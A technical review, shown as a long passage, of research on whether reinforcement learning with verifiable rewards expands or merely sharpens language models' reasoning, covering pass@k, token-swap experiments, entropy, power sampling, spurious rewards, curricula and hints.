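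sound reasoning: (α − pα − (1 − p)β) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: (β − pα − (1 − p)β) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning, so sound reasoning becomes more common. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36. A right answer reached by flawed reasoning still gets +1.69, the same as one reached by sound reasoning, so flawed reasoning becomes less common only because it usually leads to a wrong answer.

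The assumption that α exceeds β can fail. If a misconception reliably gives the right answer to a problem, training reinforces the misconception. The training signal also disappears once every answer in a group is right. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model eventually answered most training questions correctly on nearly every attempt. But on those questions, the median share of correct answers that had sound reasoning was only about 0.7, and the reward could no longer improve it.

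This theorem is compatible with sharpening. It describes how sound reasoning that the model already produces becomes more frequent, and if p is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. It also doesn't cover problems outside the training set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Their case for expansion depends on the AIME results.

Correct responses from RLVR-trained models were better training data than correct responses from their base models, which is further evidence that the training improves reasoning. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct responses, its accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct responses from the RLVR-trained model instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the trained model's 74.8%. Wen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on responses from DAPO-32B nearly reproduced DAPO-32B's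 pass@1.

Kim and colleagues infer that RLVR produced good responses that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment does not rule out that training instead made rare good responses common. Either way, the trained model's solutions differ from the base model's in ways that pass@k does not measure.

### How much of the crossing is luck?

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might come from guessing. For the hardest problems, which a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they checked by hand for at least one correct solution with valid reasoning.

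| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Qwen2.5-7B was asked to answer the 30 AIME problems without reasoning, to find those that could be guessed. Problems it got right at least once, but in fewer than 5% of attempts, were removed, which left 18. The pass@k curves still showed a similar pattern on these 18.

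The checks show that luck does not explain all of the 7-billion-parameter base model's rare successes. But the AIME check covered only a handful of problems, and the filter catches blind guesses, not flawed reasoning like that in the rhombus example.

The reasoning is also hard for people to judge. Yue and colleagues present the base model's solution to a problem about the possessions of 900 residents as an example of correct reasoning. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It then subtracts one sum from the other, which cancels the errors and gives the right answer, 73. The method is valid, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

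The two groups also studied different trained models. The hand checks in mathematics compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on GSM8K and the MATH training set. The lasting gap in CoT-Pass@K appeared for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 17,000 problems. Both findings could be correct if the larger model learned more from its training.

Coding tasks avoid the judging problem because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found crossing curves on these tasks too, including for DeepCoder-14B, so guessing cannot explain all crossing curves.

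The evidence on code is mixed. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, which started from the same distilled model. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than the distilled model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1-7B also solved more on version 6, the only version they tested it on. Its gain came only from medium and hard problems. *The Invisible Leash* tested the same two models with 2,048 attempts and found no gain.

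| LiveCodeBench version | Distilled model | AceReason-Nemotron-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 63.4% | 62.6% |

The larger number of attempts may have let the distilled model catch up, or the two studies may have used different problems or sampling settings. Until someone repeats both tests under the same conditions, these models are not good evidence for either side.

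Correct answers on Minerva are less likely to be lucky guesses than those on AIME, since many are not whole numbers from a known range. The base model's 9-point lead on Minerva is therefore some of the strongest evidence that a training run reduced coverage. The strongest evidence for a gain in mathematics is the CoT-Pass@K result on AIME 2025, but it comes from one trained model, 30 problems and an automated judge.

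### What a finite number of attempts can establish

Failures alone set only an upper limit on a model's success rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is 1.2% after 256 attempts that all fail, and 0.04%, or about one success in 2,700 attempts, after 8,192. Failures can also result from the sampling settings. With top-p at 0.95, the base model never samples a token with 4% probability when another token has 96%, so it can't produce a solution that requires the less likely token, although it could under unrestricted sampling.

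A success within k attempts shows that the base model can reach the right answer, but not that the trained model solves the problem the same way. Pass@k measures only whether at least one attempt succeeded, so two models can have identical scores and use different methods. Finding out whether their methods differ requires comparing their responses token by token, or testing whether a better sampling method can draw equally good responses from the base model without training.

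The comparison becomes less informative when the number of attempts, k, is very large. As k grows, each model's chance of at least one correct answer approaches 100% on every problem it has any chance of solving, and more problems are solved by luck. The most convincing evidence that training adds new abilities would be a task with hard-to-guess answers on which the base model fails every attempt and the trained model often succeeds. If the base model failed 1,024 times and the trained model succeeded in half of its attempts, training would have raised the success rate by a factor of at least 170, at 95% confidence.

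## What changes in the model's output when it is trained this way?

In open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, training changes only a small share of the model's token choices, but these changes account for most of the gain in accuracy. Researchers have also tried to get the same gain without a verifier, by making the base model produce its already likely responses more often. This works fairly well on easier mathematics but poorly on competition problems.

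### Where the two models differ

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, one from DAPO and one from a GRPO project called SimpleRL. At every token in the trained models' solutions to AIME 2024 problems, they measured how much the base and trained models' next-token probabilities differed given the same preceding text. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and about 0.69 when they have no likely token in common.

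The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain its low divergence. Fine-tuning the same base model on written solutions changed far more positions.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few differences matter by having one model write a solution and letting the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

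| Model writing the text | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Test | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 38 | 3.9% | 8 → 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | AIME 2024 | 29 | 5% | 26 → 8 |
| Base | DAPO | AIME 2024 | 280 | 7.8% | 8 → 44 |
| DAPO | Base | AIME 2024 | 173 | 10.1% | 45 → 8 |
| Base | DAPO | AIME 2025 | 230 | 6.5% | 5 → 33 |
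| DAPO | Base | AIME 2025 | 181 | 9.9% | 32 → 4 |

Swapping a few dozen to a few hundred tokens was enough to add or remove the whole accuracy gain. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so no single token was decisive. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of different token swaps in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Their rule uses the trained model's most likely token wherever it differs from the base model's most likely token, and samples from the base model everywhere else.

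| How the text was written | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, using the base model's own top token where the two models' top tokens differ | 14.7 |
| Trained model's top token where they differ (about 4% of tokens) | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Swapping in just the first word, "Alright", recovered about a third of the gain, and the later swaps contributed more. Sampling less randomly at the same places helped only a little, so most of the swaps' benefit came from the trained model's choice of words.

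Those choices are hard to imitate with a simple rule. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain section headings reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the swaps were ordinary changes of wording.

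The model may have learned a lot even though the number of swaps is small. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may play much better, and giving that advice takes a grandmaster's skill. In these experiments, the trained model reads the whole text and decides where to intervene and what to write.

The mixture of the base and trained models also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is probably real (the 95% interval is 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Mixing the models can therefore make use of the trained model's better choices while losing less variety.

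### New tokens or reordered candidates?

Meng and colleagues also checked how the base model had ranked the tokens that training promoted. Where the base and trained models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL, so training mostly reordered existing candidates. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

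Reordering likely tokens can still produce a response that the base model would almost never write. Suppose a solution depends on 38 choices and the base model makes each one with probability 0.3. It would make all 38 in about one of every 10²⁰ attempts. This example exaggerates the difficulty, because many other wordings would also lead to the right answer, and base models solve many of these problems within a few hundred attempts. But it shows why the ranking of single tokens is not enough to determine whether training makes new problems solvable.

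### One direction in each weight matrix

The changes to the model's parameters are also simple in one respect. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. The difference between a matrix before and after training can be split into components, each of which detects one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the full difference contains 16.8 million numbers, while one component can be described with 8,192.

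In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took each difference between the trained and base models' weights, kept only its largest component, enlarged that to the size of the full difference and added it to the base model. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the result reached on average 99% of the trained model's accuracy. This figure is a ratio of accuracies, although they describe it as 99% of the gain. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, 99% of the final accuracy would be 79.2%, or 92% of the gain. Models trained to imitate written solutions needed many more components.

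The largest component also moved in nearly a straight line during training. For Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO, extrapolating from the first 40% of training gave an average score of 53.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.3 without extrapolation and 53.4 after full training. With GRPO, the extrapolated model scored 49.4, about two points below the fully trained model.

These results fit the earlier finding that LoRA can match full training with very few trainable parameters. The change in behaviour could still be large, because the model applies the changed matrices at every token.

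### Falling entropy

The trained model usually becomes more certain of its next token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models without a KL penalty. Within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with

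R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants. As entropy approaches zero, R approaches b − a. If the formula holds, a model that has used up its entropy has also stopped improving.

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that correct responses are usually more likely than wrong ones to begin with. Rewarding them therefore concentrates probability further, which is one reason entropy falls. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping also affects entropy, with the upper limit on each update reducing it and the lower limit increasing it. This helps explain why DAPO's higher upper limit kept responses varied.

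Losing entropy has drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the models that lost the most entropy also had the least accurate confidence. In the documentation of the training library verl, Cui and colleagues report that limiting the drop in entropy raised average scores by 2.0 points over GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

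The formula describes a correlation, and falling entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. Meng and colleagues note that entropy rises steadily under DAPO's higher limit, yet DAPO still improves the model. In an experiment described below, entropy kept falling while accuracy collapsed.

### Two meanings of sharpening

So far, sharpening has meant moving probability towards solutions that the verifier accepts. Many papers use the word for moving probability towards whatever the model already finds likely, right or wrong. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, combine the two in one formula:

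π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^α × exp( R(y)/β )

Raising α above 1 favours likely responses. Reducing β gives more weight to the verifier's reward, as in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The table applies each change to a hypothetical model with three possible responses.

| | Base model | Favouring likely responses (α = 4, no reward) | Favouring accepted responses (α = 1, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
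| Wrong response | 50% | 87% | 12% |
| Correct response A | 30% | 11% | 53% |
| Correct response B | 20% | 2% | 35% |

Favouring likely responses reduces the success rate from 50% to 13% here, because the most likely response is wrong. If that response were correct and the other two were wrong, the success rate would rise to 87%. Without a verifier, sharpening relies on the model already giving correct responses a higher probability than wrong ones.

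### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested how much those preferences can achieve without any training. Its method, power sampling, aims to draw each response y with probability proportional to π_base(y)^α, the base model's probability of y raised to the power α = 4.

Lowering the temperature raises the probability of each token to the power α, rather than the probability of the whole response, and this gives a different result. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 40%, and another leads to three responses with probability 20% each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it chooses the second 69% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses the first 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours openings with one likely continuation over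 openings with several less likely ones.

Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm compares how likely the base model finds the old and new versions. Apart from a correction for how the model proposed them, it always accepts a likelier version, and accepts one that is half as likely with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.
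4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

The table compares the results with GRPO training on mathematics problems.

| | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
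| GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 56.1 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in mathematics and did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems unlike those used in the GRPO training. However, lowering the temperature alone produced 60–80% of power sampling's gain on MATH-500. With many attempts per problem, power sampling solved as many MATH-500 problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer.

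Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for responses that averaged 679 tokens. With the same block size, that factor grows in proportion to length, so responses ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that targets the same distribution and is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. The power distribution differs from the base model mostly at a few positions where the model is uncertain, so Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, save computation by rewriting mainly at those positions.

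Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and 23.1% for the trained model. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 22.9% for the trained model, but always taking the most likely token did about as well as power sampling. Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from training.

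Response length may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Karan and Du's comparison, GRPO lengthened responses only from 600 to 671 tokens. The model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME problem, twice as many as its base model. Power sampling did not reproduce the benefits of this longer reasoning, and it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%.

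### Training a model on its own likelihood

Mittal and colleagues compared the two kinds of sharpening, using the same training method for both. They rewarded one set of models for correct answers and the other for text to which the base model assigned high probability. All three starting models were instruction-tuned.

| | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
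| Base model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 |
| Trained on likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| Trained on likelihood, end of training | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Trained on correct answers, end of training | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 |

Training on likelihood helped at first but then made the models much worse, even as the likelihood reward kept rising. This happened because the reward tended to favor short responses, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. A careful 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.00003, while a hasty 10-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total of about 0.001, roughly 37 times as high. When Mittal and colleagues calculated the likelihood over a fixed number of tokens instead, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0 rather than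 19.6.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a related reward for low entropy. That reward is averaged over tokens, so it does not automatically favour short responses.

The collapse also makes it less clear why power sampling works. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to draw from the distribution that power sampling targets, with α = 4, and the trained model scored 19.8, compared with 65.8 for power sampling. They conclude that sampling methods help largely because limited computation keeps them from fully reaching their target distribution.

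The reported scores for power sampling may be too low. With α = 1, the sampler's target is the base model itself, so the two should score the same. But on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, the sampler scored 47.7 and the base model scored 58.3. The implementation or the settings apparently lowered the sampler's score by about 10 points. This does not affect the comparison between the two training rewards, where rewarding correct answers gave better and more stable results on all three models.

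Rewarding correct answers increased the share of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts from 45.6% to 66.7%. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not solve the additional problems.

### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one model improved even when trained on meaningless rewards, although such training should fail if the verifier's information matters so much. The abstract reports the following gains on MATH-500 from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several kinds of reward.

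| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 13.8 |

The effect of faulty rewards depended on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The review describes three competing explanations.

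Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Random rewards should raise and lower that probability equally on average. But the upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, so behaviours that are already common in the model's output can become more so. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such behaviour is reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to give right answers. If so, random rewards would sharpen the model towards outputs that were already likely, which would help only models whose likely outputs are good.

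Other researchers blame contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them correctly from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

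The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. Its supporters calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they found gains from random rewards in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence from two OLMo-2 checkpoints, which changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also had very different results depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

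Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the base model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, tested their base models under unfavourable conditions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt format. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the sampling temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

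The explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured in a single experiment how much each contributes. Contamination is the most serious problem for other research, because it affects any test of these Qwen models on MATH-500. For example, it could have inflated the results of power sampling, since a method that favours likely text also favours memorised solutions. Power sampling did raise another model's score on the same test, that of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, from 40.0% to 50.8%, but lowering the temperature alone raised it to 47.8%.

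## Under what conditions does training produce new solutions?

Outcome rewards can teach a model to solve problems it failed in all of 128 attempts, if something helps it earn a first reward. Partial credit, easier related problems and hints have provided this help for open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training can also make hard problems solvable by improving the separate skills they combine. In the same kind of experiment, though, models did not invent a method missing from their earlier training.

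### Partial credit

To create a task that no model could have memorised, Sun, Cao and colleagues turned Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010, into a small programming language (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025). Each program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, using only two kinds of instruction. One removes the colour at the front of the tape and chooses the next step based on that colour, and the other adds a colour at the end. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others.

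Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. At 95% confidence, 128 failures on a single puzzle are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, but 12,800 failures across similar puzzles limit the average rate to about 0.02%. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using three reward schemes.

| Reward | Programs that passed every test |
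|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Under 0.01%; the reward itself levelled off after about 100 steps |
| Share of tests passed at first, then all or nothing | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit helps because it distinguishes between failures. Suppose four programs pass 2, 2, 3 and 5 of 10 tests. With an all-or-nothing reward, this group gives GRPO no signal. With partial credit their advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63, and the model moves towards the best of the failed programs. (This is still an outcome reward, since each finished program gets one score.)

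Partial credit can also reward programs that don't lead to a complete solution. If 6 of the 10 test tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects everything scores 0.6, while an early attempt at the real pattern may score less. This may be why training with partial credit alone got stuck. As a warm-up, partial credit only has to make complete solutions common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce them. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one complete solution in about half of the steps.

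The result is some of the clearest evidence of expansion, because the base model failed thousands of times, the trained model solved the whole test set, and a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. But the idea behind the solutions may not have been new to the model. The puzzles resemble finite automata, a standard topic in computer science, and the model may have learned to use an unfamiliar language to express something it already knew.

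Sun and colleagues saw similar sudden rises with Nemotron-14B and on other tasks. They call this grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible progress. But the warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and the share of programs that passed every test stayed at zero.

### Easier problems first

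Training on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only with the right type of puzzle. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. One family required programs that recognise tapes matching a pattern, and the other required programs that read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The model went on to master HAS almost completely after training on the pattern puzzles, but its success rate stayed low after training on the number puzzles.

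Adding unrelated easy problems to the training set can even reduce the gains on hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) collected competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Training on 256 of these raised the average success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. With 256 easier problems added, the rate on the hard ones reached only 8.2%, and with 1,000 added it reached 2.2%.

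The proposed explanation is ray interference, in which the model keeps improving on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of those where it does not. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a related one did much less harm. Easy problems did help with others of similar difficulty, and adding 1,000 of them raised the score on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 61.9%.

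These results fit the earlier experiments with chains and arithmetic equations, where the easy and hard problems required the same skill. Easy problems seem to help with hard ones when they exercise the skill the hard ones need.

Training only on easy problems can also reduce coverage. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model on two sets of about 4,000 problems each. The model had solved each easy problem in 7 or 8 of 8 attempts, and each hard problem in at most one. Training on the easy set lowered pass@k at large k, while training on the hard set raised it, though much more slowly. This suggests that some coverage losses in other experiments came from the choice of training problems rather than from outcome rewards themselves.

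*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports broader gains. Its method repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows how hard the problem is for it.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model learns to imitate them.
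3. The model trains with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points.

One of the models trained with this curriculum started with only the problems it had never solved and finished with problems of every difficulty, so the curriculum does not simply move from easy to hard, despite its name. The teacher's solutions also added outside information that was missing from the ordinary RLVR runs, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

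The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scores 0.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256. Li and colleagues cite the model's official documentation, which gives 76.0% with one attempt. A short length limit or a disabled reasoning mode could explain the difference. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to answer under those conditions, and Cai and colleagues' study is weak evidence that training made new problems solvable.

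### Hints and partial solutions

A hint can make a first success much more likely. Suppose a model finds the first half of a solution in 1% of attempts, and completes the second half in 1% of the attempts where it has the first. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt contains the first half, the model succeeds about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for training to make progress. But the model may still fail to solve the problem without the hint.

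Li and colleagues took the 26,000 hardest problems from a public collection and added the beginning of a solution written by DeepSeek-R1 to each prompt as a hint. The hint was half of the solution for the first 100 training steps and a quarter for the next 1,900. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. No model received hints during testing.

| Nemotron-1.5B | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
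| Before training | 53.1 |
| Trained for 2,000 steps without hints | 60.4 |
| Trained for 1,100 steps with hints | 61.1 |
| Trained for 2,000 steps with hints | 63.3 |

Most of the 10.2-point gain remained without hints, which added only 2.9 points. Hints mainly sped up training, which reached the same level in about half as many steps. They also helped at larger numbers of attempts, where the gains from training without hints tapered off.

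A quarter of a solution is a weak hint. Before training, the model failed all 8 attempts on 3,812 problems without a hint, 3,155 with a quarter of the solution, and only 143 with half. Most of the training therefore used prompts nearly as hard as the originals. A final stage without hints brought no further improvement.

With 32 attempts per problem, the number of unsolved problems fell from 5 to 2 on AIME 2024 and from 6 to 3 on AIME 2025. This total drop of six is weak evidence of new abilities, since a model that fails a problem 32 times can still have a success rate of up to 9% on it.

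For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that, given as a hint, let the base model succeed at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. HMMT 2025 in the next table is a university-run mathematics competition that was not part of the training data. All scores are percentages.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
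|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard, with and without hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| Hard, with and without hints, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

Hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. They let the model earn rewards on the hard problems early, before the easy ones could dominate the updates. The model was trained on the same hard problems it was scored on, so the HMMT scores are better evidence that it learned something general.

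When the researchers retested the base model on the hard problems, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts, so at least some of the problems were within its reach. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts. If every problem had that rate, pass@16 would be 8.7%, close to the measured 7.4%, so rare successes were probably spread over many of the problems. This explains how training without hints could make progress. If the base model were allowed 1,000 attempts per problem, much of the gain would count as sharpening.

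Practice with hints may help a model solve problems without them because reasoning models often restate and recheck what they are given. Training does not make the model more likely to write the prompt, which includes the hint, but it can reinforce these restatements because the model generates them. Qu and colleagues tested a similar explanation by telling the model to continue from the hint without repeating or paraphrasing it. The model then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them.

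Supervised training on the full human solutions did much worse. The model then solved hard problems in 2.0% of attempts, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. The researchers think the human writing style disrupted the model's own way of reasoning. With hints, the model gets information from the solution but still learns from text it wrote itself.

### Ten skills in a row

A model may also fail a problem because it requires many sub-skills, even if the model can apply each one separately. Suppose a task requires ten sub-skills, and the model applies each one correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It completes the task in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.95, the success rate becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

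Training has only sharpened the ten skills, but it has raised the success rate on the whole task a hundredfold. At a fixed sampling budget, whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many skills the task requires.

| Number of skills | Success rate at 0.6 each | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Success rate at 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 4% | 36% |

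With 1,000 attempts, the gain from the same training is sharpening on the ten-skill task and usually expansion on the twenty-skill task. The claim that RLVR only strengthens existing skills and the claim that it makes new problems solvable can therefore both be right about the same model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of algebra. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. For example, combining (A, C, Z) with (B, B, C) gives (B, D, B). The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

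Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The experiment supports the ten-skill argument, but more than three quarters of the unsolved problems did not reach the threshold. Part of the gain could come from learning the notation or the answer format, since the average reward on single operations started near zero and rose sharply within 100 training steps. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, which can make a chain that depends on those operations harder to complete.

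### Does practising parts teach a model to combine them?

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the model already knows how to combine the steps. Combining them is easy in the invented algebras, because the model applies one kind of operation repeatedly. Other tasks require the model to work out which skills to use and in what order.

In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often reached over 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they struggled with problems that required both. Accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near 0% in most settings.

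Sun and colleagues got a better result with programs that simulate bouncing objects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on scenes with a single complication, such as a moving container or gravity. For some new combinations of two complications, it then wrote correct programs for 60–70% of scenes, up from almost none before training. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can merge two modules, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect two techniques. The model still scored near zero on scenes with special conditions that make an object's path repeat exactly, and in the single digits on much harder versions of the scenes it had trained on.

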